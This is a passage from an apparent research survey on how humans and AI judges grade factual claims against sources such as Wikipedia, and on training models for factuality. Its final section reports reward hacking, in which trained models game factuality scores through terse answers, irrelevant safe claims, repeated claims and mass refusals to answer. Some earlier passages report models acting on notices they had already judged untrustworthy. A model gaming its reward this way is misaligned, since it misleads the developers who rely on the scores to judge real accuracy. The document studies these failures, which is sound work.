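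The annotators agreed outright on 329 claims, or 89%. Their kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 for support and 0.82 for independence. This agreement is at least as good as that on support among the trained raters who applied Attributable to Identified Sources.

The task was easier than most fact-checking. Both annotators had the same packet, so neither had to decide when to stop searching. "Unsupported" meant only that the packet contained no support, so they didn't have to find out whether a jacket was waterproof.

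Three automated judges did much worse with the same evidence:

| Judge | Same label as the people | Kappa | Share of unsupported claims it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 41.9% | 0.21 | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52.2% | 0.30 | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63.0% | 0.44 | 81.9% |

When a judge labeled a claim unsupported, it was right at least 92% of the time. Its usual mistake was to accept unsupported claims, so factuality scores from such a judge would be too high. Xia and colleagues had set a minimum kappa of 0.60 in advance, and none of the three judges reached it. All three are small or inexpensive models, and two belong to the same family, so a stronger judge might reach the threshold.

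Two people can also agree on a standard that the rubric's designers did not intend. In Xia and colleagues' study, the annotators chose "unsupported" for five basic statements about what a product was, but the designers had expected "merely asserted by the seller". The ranking system penalized only unsupported claims, so with the human labels, plain and honest listings reached the top three in 40% of cases, down from 70%. Xia and colleagues have not settled who was right, and they want annotators to record their reasons next time, as Rashkin and colleagues' raters did in their pilot.

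### Accurate, unsupported or disputed

Graders of ordinary AI answers have no fixed set of sources to check against. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how well people check facts on the open web, with and without help from an AI. They call their goal "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform people.

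They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the answer key. Online workers then researched the same sentences and labeled each one accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of checking.

The researchers scored every label except "accurate" as "inaccurate", so the results can't show whether people could tell an unsupported sentence from a disputed one. The instructions were also ambiguous. They defined a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, which is true of almost any claim about a village that nobody has written about. A rater could just as reasonably label such a claim unsupported, and it would then count as inaccurate. Wikipedia's verifiability policy would keep such a claim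 out of an article.

Individual workers matched the answer key 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several workers matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 87.7%. It searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict.

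On the 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Using the workers' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping workers with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only one that significantly improved average accuracy. Individual accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, but worse than workers with no help when it was wrong. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent this. With evidence-only help for the workers, the combined system reached 91.3%.

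Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since many of the workers had taken part before. In a later round, unaided workers reached 82.7% on the full set. Showing workers evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. A developer who gives graders an AI assistant would therefore need to keep testing whether it helps.

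The distinction that Jain and colleagues merged seems difficult to draw. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled the same 60 AI-written passages as true, unverifiable, misleading or false, with a kappa of only 0.15. They agreed completely on which passages were problematic, and every disagreement was between "true" and "unverifiable". Kappa can be low when most items belong in one category, and most of these passages were true, so the figure probably overstates the disagreement. Still, a guideline with a "not yet supported" label should specify how long to search before using it, because graders who search longer will find support for claims that others call unverifiable.

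### Neutral wording

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The researchers used a collection of passages that editors had rewritten between 2004 and 2019 because they considered the wording biased. Three models labeled 300 passages as biased or neutral, half from before a rewrite and half from after. Some prompts gave only a minimal definition of neutrality, some quoted the policy, and some added a description of the kinds of bias in the collection. The researchers tried each prompt with and without ten examples of editors' past decisions.

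The models were right in 58% of 5,358 judgments, where guessing would get 50%. Changing the instructions made no statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. In prompts without examples, adding the policy text raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59% to 63%, the best result, but lowered ChatGPT 3.5's from 57% to 53%.

The models also made opposite mistakes. When given no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral Medium labeled too many neutral. GPT-4's errors were about evenly divided. All three did best on biased passages with an obvious clue, such as the word "brilliant", but they sometimes flagged a strong word regardless of its context. For example, one passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 classified this as an opinion stated as fact, although the passage had attributed the opinion to the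 advertisement, as the policy recommends.

Some of the low accuracy may be due to the answer key. Each label came from a single editor, and the models did not see the rest of the article. In one case, the original text said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions, and the editor's supposedly neutral version said it "treats" them. The researchers did not have a panel of editors label the same passages, so nobody knows how well editors would score.

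GPT-4 was better at rewriting than at labeling. When it rewrote 200 biased passages, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed. But it changed much more than the editors did, and they had removed only 37% of the words it removed. For example, an editor deleted "unfortunately" from a passage about a language spoken in Java, while GPT-4 also rephrased the explanation of why few people used the language.

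The researchers then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. They may have mistaken polish for neutrality, although some of the AI versions were more cautious, such as one that used "claims to treat" for the herbal clinic. Either way, a developer who tuned a neutrality rubric to crowdworkers' preferences would not end up with the standard that Wikipedia's editors apply.

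Ashkinaze and colleagues think editors rely on more than the policy's text to reach a neutral article. They quote Joseph Reagle's view that Wikipedians understand neutrality less as an end result than "as a process". In three years, editors of the article on clean coal technology rewrote its 39 facts 142 times, and by one estimate 40% of all Wikipedia edits go to coordination between editors. An editor who is unsure about a word can read the talk page, see how others settled a similar dispute, and change the text again if someone objects. A model given only the policy has no access to those discussions, past decisions or objections. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest giving models the talk pages, training them on past decisions, or having several models deliberate.

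This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The ten examples were a small set of precedents. They did not significantly improve accuracy, though they reduced the share of passages that ChatGPT 3.5 called biased to 59%. But the researchers picked the examples at random from the same topic, whereas an editor would look for the most similar case.

Newer models made better use of examples on a related task. *BAIT* (2026) tested six recent models on identifying which cognitive biases a news article might trigger in its readers. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.62 without examples and from 0.64 to 0.69 with ten, close to the 0.745 between two human annotators. The weakest models gained the most, and three examples were not enough for most models. Even with examples, no model identified the exact set of biases for more than 13% of articles.

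Newer models still disagree widely about neutrality. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four of them the same definition of neutrality, adapted from Wikipedia's policy, and asked them to rate articles about 1,394 politicians from both encyclopedias. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated 25% neutral. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on a sample, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The models may already have learned the policy from Wikipedia's pages, but if so, they learned to apply it very differently. The study had no answer key, so it can't show which model was closer to what editors would decide.

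Despite this, all four models found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia. They agreed on which encyclopedia was more neutral but not on how neutral an article has to be. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study also only had to choose the better of two articles, and it matched human annotators on 84% of its verdicts. Graders may therefore get more consistent results by asking which of two answers is more neutral than by asking whether one answer is neutral enough.

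### Poor sources

Something similar happens when models have to judge sources. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times, Reddit and a fan fiction site, and each had a matching web address. The researchers told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources and gave them three tasks:

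1. **Ignoring a dubious source.** The only document that answers the question is unreliable, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should use the reliable one.
3. **Filtering.** The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one.

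The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

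OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction, but when it had only the fan fiction, it repeated the story's claims. A grader that behaved this way would do well on disputed claims with plenty of coverage but badly on an obscure claim supported only by an unreliable page, because it would have no better source for comparison.

When asked separately, all the models could identify the more reliable sources. In one filtering test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. In a test with real news articles, it detected that two documents gave different colors for Colin Powell's shirt and identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy, but still answered that it didn't know the color.

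The documents were artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Kanaan and colleagues found the same gap in later tests that included the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. Five models rated the credibility of false notices, such as fake payment requests, and then a user asked them to act on the notices. Even after rating a notice untrustworthy, the models carried out the harmful action 27% (Gemini) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. The four models other than Gemini were fairly small, and acting on a notice is different from grading a claim, so these rates don't predict how often a good LLM judge would accept a bad source.

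Rating the notice first did help, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers skipped that step. This supports the order in WebGPT's procedure, where contractors rated sources before judging claims.

A general warning about misinformation was less selective. It reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%. A grader that receives a similar warning might reject good sources along with bad ones, so a developer should test it on both.

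### Labels that sway the grader

Knowing where a text came from can also affect how people judge its content. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. The researchers told different participants that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI help, or an AI with human help. A control group saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI help.

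Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label, but fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, compared with 2.53 for the AI label and 2.40 for no label. The "human with AI help" label had almost the same effect as "human". People who saw either of those two labels finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean they read less carefully.

These labels described the type of author rather than the publisher, and the participants were judging arguments, not citations. A respected newspaper's name could still plausibly make a grader too quick to accept that an article supports a claim. A guideline could reduce this risk by having graders compare the claim with the passage before they see who published it, and then rate the publisher separately.

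The labels barely affected how three language models rated the same comments, but the models differed in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave sound comments an average of 3.59, GPT-5.2 gave them 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 2.85. If a developer set the passing score at 3, the average sound comment would pass with Gemini and GPT-5.2 but fail with Claude. Having each model score the same set of items with known answers would reveal this difference before anyone compared their results.

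## Which claims does a source-based test grade wrongly?

A grader who checks claims against published sources can mark down a true claim because no acceptable source contains it, or pass a false or unsupported claim because a source seems to back it up. Under stricter source rules, the grader usually passes fewer false or unsupported claims but marks down more true ones.

### Unverifiable claims and false ones

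In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects it had linked to there, and continued this way until it had roughly a million articles. The researchers picked 1,000 at random, and Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567. Another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, took up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject.

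Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning that the Wikipedia article did not settle them either way. Factual precision, which counts every claim without support as a failure, would be 68.4%. Saeed and Razniewski also calculated a score that leaves out the unverifiable claims:

supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims)

By that measure the same articles averaged 97.1%. Neither figure is the share of claims that are true. If the labels are right, that share could be between 68.4% (if every unverifiable claim is false) and almost 99% (if every one is true).

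The unverifiable share depended heavily on how obscure the subject was. The table groups articles by how many links separated them from the article on Bush.

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects that Wikipedia covers | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
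| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted hardly changed between two links out and six links out. But a grader who counted unverifiable claims as errors would conclude that the model made nearly three times as many mistakes at six links as at two.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence did not cover what it knew. Their results don't establish this. If a model invents a birthplace for a minor engineer, Wikipedia probably won't contradict it, because the article may not give a birthplace. Experienced Wikipedia editors have also noticed that chatbots invent more when the subject is obscure. Some of the unverifiable claims are therefore likely to be false, and estimating how many would require researching a sample of them.

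Even the 1.2% is uncertain. A person checked 99 of the judge's labels, 33 of each kind, and mostly agreed with the judge about supported and unverifiable claims. But because the check included only 33 supported claims, one missed contradiction among them would represent about 2% of all the claims in the articles.

A grader can reduce the number of unverifiable claims by looking beyond Wikipedia, which supports only about two-fifths of the biographical claims that the wider web supports. But adding sources can still leave many claims unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski also searched 133 vetted websites, using up to three pages per subject, and found usable evidence on 779 of the 1,000 subjects. Those pages contradicted 0.7% of the claims and left 42.8% unverifiable.

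### Knowledge that nobody has published

Some claims appear in no source because the people who know about them have never written them down. In 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation funded the Oral Citations Project, led by Achal Prabhala, a member of its advisory board. According to the project's introduction, quoted in No Tech Magazine's *People Are Knowledge* (2012), most printed knowledge comes from rich economies, though "restricting citation sources makes the enterprise workable". *When Knowledge Isn’t Written, Does It Still Count?*, a 2011 New York Times article reprinted by the Centre for Internet & Society, reports that some critics wanted to rethink the whole Western tradition of footnotes.

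Ford's *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed* describes how volunteers interviewed people in a village in Limpopo, South Africa, and telephoned others in Kannur, a city in the Indian state of Kerala. They put the recordings and transcripts on Wikimedia Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation's media library, and cited them in Wikipedia articles. One article was about surr, a game that children used to play in the villages of northern India. Its sources were interviews with two Indian public servants about their experience of the game.

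On the reliable sources noticeboard, one editor dismissed an interviewee as "simply a layperson", and another objected that the person who uploaded the recording was not a professional ethnographer. Ziko van Dijk, a longtime volunteer with a doctorate in history, made a better argument on a mailing list. He said that people's memories are unreliable and that one person's account may be true only of the place where they grew up, so a scholar needs to record several people and compare what they say. Ting Chen, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, replied that scholars cannot pay attention to everything and that Wikipedia did not have to work like a traditional encyclopedia.

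The mailing list discussion ended within a week without consensus. Opponents removed the links to the recordings, and by the time of Ford's study the article's only linked citation was a newspaper story about the game. The article still existed after ten years but had little detail.

Van Dijk was right that two players can't establish how everyone played surr, but they are good evidence of how they played it themselves, and the article could have attributed the rules to them. Readers could also have played the recordings, which is much easier than finding the small-town magazine that editors argued about in 2003. But no independent person had checked the players' story. Independent checking matters most on obscure subjects, where an invention can last for years. In *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, El Louadi (2025) gives the example of Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal deity that had a Wikipedia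 article from 2006 to 2015.

In 2011, a source-based grader would probably have given no credit to a chatbot that described surr correctly. Such a grader is likely to give the least credit to answers about places with little published material. In Saeed and Razniewski's study, Wikipedia contradicted 2.3% of DeepSeek's claims on each of two topics, the American civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. But 24.8% of the colonization claims were unverifiable, compared with 17.4% of the civil rights claims.

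### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical result can be certain before any independent source reports it. In a formal proof, every step is basic enough for a computer to check, and mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI obtained an AI-written proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and put both versions in a public repository.

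For a week, the conjecture was proven but had no published source. Publication did not immediately satisfy Wikipedia's rules either, because OpenAI is not an independent source on its own achievements and exceptional claims need several good sources. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Meanwhile, a grader relying on older sources would have accepted the false statement that the conjecture was still open and rejected the true statement that it had been proven.

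A grader who runs the Lean file has better evidence than a refereed paper usually provides. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification of an earlier OpenAI proof, about the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, "all but guarantees its correctness". Published papers come with no such guarantee. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. All were minor and correctable.

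Quanta Magazine describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced it in 2013, but the first version had problems, and the proof eventually exceeded 500 pages. A computer verified it in November 2026. For 13 years, a grader could have cited Helfgott's work as a source for the result without being able to tell whether the proof was sound.

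The computer checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the conjecture. Early attempts to automate the translation into Lean went badly. In a May 2026 paper, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the paper was full of errors. Experts were satisfied with Axiom Math's later work.

Lean also can't check claims about a proof's history. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started working on the Navier-Stokes problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using, and OpenAI denied this. A grader checking a claim about that dispute needs ordinary sources.

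Wikipedia's defenders can fairly reply that an encyclopedia can wait for a reliable source to publish a result. Its rule developed partly to keep out amateur physics theories, which did not come with a file that anyone could run to check them. Most other unpublished results don't either. A new laboratory measurement, for example, may be correct, but a grader can't repeat the experiment. The case for an exception therefore covers only results that a grader can check directly.

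### Calculation and inference

A grader needs Wikipedia's exception for routine arithmetic. Without it, an AI answer that gives a bridge's length as 305 meters would fail if the source gives it as 1,000 feet.

Some calculations that look routine can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose one census counted 50,000 people in a city and the next counted 40,000. An answer that the population fell by 20% is fine if both censuses covered the same area, but misleading if the city gave up a suburb in between.

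Graders can also miss support when the evidence is spread across a page. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence behind the claims in Wikipedia biographies. When a claim in the main text depended on more than one sentence of its source, those sentences were on average 8.7 sentences apart. The scores of ColBERTv2, a search program used to find the evidence, fell by more than 10 points with each additional sentence a claim needed. An automated grader that sees only the best-matching passage may therefore call a claim unsupported when the rest of its support is elsewhere on the page. A second program, which reasoned about the search results before ranking them, improved the order.

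Inferences are harder to grade. Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. One source reports that the first drug slows the breakdown of the second, and another reports that high levels of the second can disturb the heart's rhythm. A chatbot that warns against the combination has given a useful answer, but neither source contains the warning. A Wikipedia editor would have to leave the warning out until someone published it.

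The policy has good reason for this, since the first drug's effect might be too small to matter and a volunteer without medical training can't tell. But people often ask chatbots for advice or judgment, and a grader who rejected every unpublished conclusion would fail many good answers. A better method is to check each premise against its source and then have someone qualified judge whether the conclusion follows.

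### How well do Wikipedia's own sources support it?

A source-based test can also make the opposite mistake and pass a claim that has no real support. Many graders treat Wikipedia as the reference, so this can happen when Wikipedia's statements don't follow from the sources they cite. Walden and colleagues checked how well cited sources supported the statements in 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4o-mini split the sentences into claims, selected up to three sentences of evidence for each, and rated the support from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Claims that scored zero or less counted as unsupported.

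Of the claims in the main text that had a readable online source, 26.5% were not supported by it. The researchers checked claims in the introductions against the rest of the same article, where Wikipedia's editors usually put the citations. The rest of the article did not support 19.3% of these claims, often because the introduction gave a date or place of birth that appeared nowhere else. The researchers could not trace 82% of introductory claims to a source, because the supporting sentences in the main text had no citation that they could check.

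A claim can therefore appear in Wikipedia without support from a reliable source. The result also gives a rough human baseline for the AI research agents that Wang and colleagues tested. About 73.5% of the checked claims in Wikipedia's main text had support, while the best agent's cited pages supported 67.6% of its statements. The six-point gap means little because the two studies covered different subjects and handled unreadable pages differently. Still, a grader who requires support for every statement in an AI answer is setting a higher standard than Wikipedia's biographies meet.

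An unsupported claim can be true, so the 26.5% is not an error rate. Many Wikipedia articles rely on books and paywalled articles that the researchers could not check. For example, a sentence might cite both a book and a web page and take a detail from the book. Editors also sometimes put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, although Walden and colleagues suspect that including the uncited sentences would make the overall result worse. The labels are uncertain too. People who rated 160 claims in a pilot agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.54), and agreement between the model's labels and theirs was about as high.

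El Louadi, who thinks academics underrate Wikipedia, cites a 2005 comparison in the journal *Nature* that found about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. This result and that of Walden and colleagues can both be right, because the *Nature* comparison measured accuracy and Walden and colleagues measured support from sources.

### When Wikipedia becomes its own source

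A source-based test can pass a made-up claim if the cited source took it from Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say as a joke that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as the source for it. Anyone who checked the reference would have found a real article in a national newspaper that used the name. Editors feared the same circular sourcing from Grokipedia.

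Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite publications that take their material from Wikipedia, but journalists seldom mention where they found an animal's nickname. Dates are more useful to a grader, because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article. The grader can find out when a claim first appeared there and then look for a source published earlier. For the coati's nickname, a careful search would have found no source published before the student's edit. A later source might still be independent, but the grader would need some sign of this, such as an interview or a document that the author had consulted.

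Errors spread through print in much the same way long before Wikipedia. In 1887 the Czech doctor Jaroslav Hlava published an article called "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"). A German journal listed the title as the author instead of Hlava, and for 50 years medical writers cited a "Dr. O. Uplavici" who never existed. El Louadi uses the story to argue, fairly, that critics hold Wikipedia to a stricter standard than print.

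AI text probably makes circular sourcing more likely, because a model can repeat an error from Wikipedia without anyone deciding to copy it, and often without naming Wikipedia. Material that a model invents can also end up in print, as it did in 2025, when the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published AI-generated reading lists that included nonexistent books. American librarians noticed a sharp increase in requests for such titles. A grader checking whether one of the books was real could have found it listed in a reputable newspaper.

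False claims can also pass from a web page into AI answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and found AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day. The paper also cites a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the responses tested. Later research attributed this repetition mainly to a lack of good coverage of the subjects.

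None of these cases went from Wikipedia to a publication and back, so they don't show how often AI causes that loop. They do suggest blocking Wikipedia and sites that copy it when searching the web for evidence, as Saeed and Razniewski did.

### Coverage against trust in Iceland

A grader can avoid many bad sources by using only an expert-vetted collection, but will then find no evidence on many questions. Einarsson and colleagues measured this trade-off in the summer of 2026, before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert-written articles from 2011 to 2013 and once using the open web.

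Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They judged each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Vetted articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, among answers that did so | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that did so | 87% | 72% |
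| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The 6% and the 35% are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag the vetted articles only for being out of date. They could flag open-web sources as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and 87 of their 110 flags were for untrustworthiness. Their most common complaints were that a source was partisan or an opinion piece. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

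When the vetted articles did not cover a question, the model usually answered that it lacked the information. Einarsson and colleagues consider this close to what a public service should do, and they recommend expanding the collection and keeping it up to date. A grader using the same collection should likewise label claims the articles don't cover "not yet supported" rather than "false". But the study tested systems that write answers, so it doesn't directly measure how many claims a grader would misjudge.

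Reviewers could not spot bad sources from the quality of the writing. Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as the others, stayed on topic about as often, and did not differ significantly in how often they avoided invented material. Reviewers were willing to publish 47% of them, compared with 81% of the others. However, most flags came from a single reviewer, and the reviewers could see which system had produced each answer. They may also have had their own views on EU membership, although the instructions asked them to judge sources by editorial standards, not political position.

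The researchers also tried to get the benefits of both methods by giving the web-search model a list of trusted sites to prefer. In a separate test, the list raised the share of citations that went to those sites from 12% to 21%. The other 79% went to sites not on the list, though some of those may also have been good sources. Because the request in the prompt had only a small effect, a developer who wants a grader to use only vetted sources would need to filter the search results.

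## What happens when models are trained to pass a factuality test?

When a Wikipedia editor uses the letter of a sourcing rule to defeat its purpose, another editor will often object. A model in training usually gets only a score, and if some answers score well without being more accurate or useful, training tends to make those answers more common, a problem known as reward hacking.

### How a score becomes a reward

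Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small Llama model at Meta to give more factual answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An automated checker splits each answer into claims and compares them with Google results, much as Loki does.
3. A program turns the counts of supported and unsupported claims into a score.
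4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and the others less likely.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, and training shifts the model toward the first answer because it scored above average. The algorithm doesn't record why that answer scored higher, which may be because it was more careful or just shorter.

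Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, rewards short answers. An answer with one supported claim scores 100%, while an answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 90%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model avoided errors by giving short, uninformative answers. The researchers first tried rewarding answers that an LLM judge preferred to the original model's, but the judge kept choosing the short ones, probably because the long ones contained so many errors. Rewarding the number of claims made the answers detailed again but somewhat less accurate.

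A model rewarded for detail can still pick safe claims. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They point out that, in the extreme case, a model could score very well by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. A model can also raise its score by repeating one true claim in different words if the checker counts each version.

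Their final reward has three parts:

reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × preferred

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail, with each extra claim adding less than the one before. "Preferred" is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, which should penalize irrelevance. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. Chen and colleagues report that, on six tests, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and answers contained 23% more supported claims.

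### Five methods on one test

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) is the first independent comparison of five such training methods. The original papers used different models, questions and judges, so their results could not be compared.

- **FLAME** ranks pairs of answers by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the better one.
- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and individual sentences as desirable or undesirable.
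- **KnowRL** rewards correct answers, gives some credit for declining to answer, and checks the facts in the model's reasoning.
- **FactGRPO** is the comparison's name for Chen and colleagues' method.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and bases the reward on it.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each paper's results using that paper's setup, but did not fully succeed for any of them. FLAME made biographies more factual, but its answers were less helpful than the paper had claimed. FactAlign's published model beat the model it started from, but a version that Amatya and colleagues retrained did not.

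They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each method on the same 495 requests for biographies, 253 other requests for long factual answers, and 1,817 short questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. A program called VeriScore split the long answers into claims and checked each claim against ten web search results.

| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Precision if irrelevant claims earn no credit | TruthfulQA questions answered correctly |
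|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

Only two gains over the original model were statistically significant, and both appeared only when irrelevant claims earned no credit. FAITH gained precision on biographies by writing about three words for each. FactGRPO's F1 score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a target of 20, rose by 0.017. That gain was no longer significant with a target of 23.

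The methods may still work, since Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a small model, and updated only a small set of added weights. Their FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, so it is weak evidence of what Chen and colleagues' full training achieves. The comparison does show that developers can't count on the published gains carrying over to a smaller training run or a different test.

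KnowRL shows how a model can score higher by declining to answer. The method gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with probability p of being right scores an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, by answering, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's published model declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. Its accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because accuracy was calculated only on the questions it answered, but its correct answers fell from nine to two. Declining is better than giving a wrong answer, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figure would think the model had learned more facts.

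### Claims that should not count

VeriScore also gave credit for text that contained little information. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", and counted them as supported claims. In another biography, it counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice because the second version had "an" instead of "a".

Irrelevant claims were more common. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model responded that it had no information about him, and then that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Relevance could add at most 0.1 to the reward, so an answer about the wrong subject lost little.

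When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other long answers, excluding FAITH. These figures are probably overestimates. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of 300 claims, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

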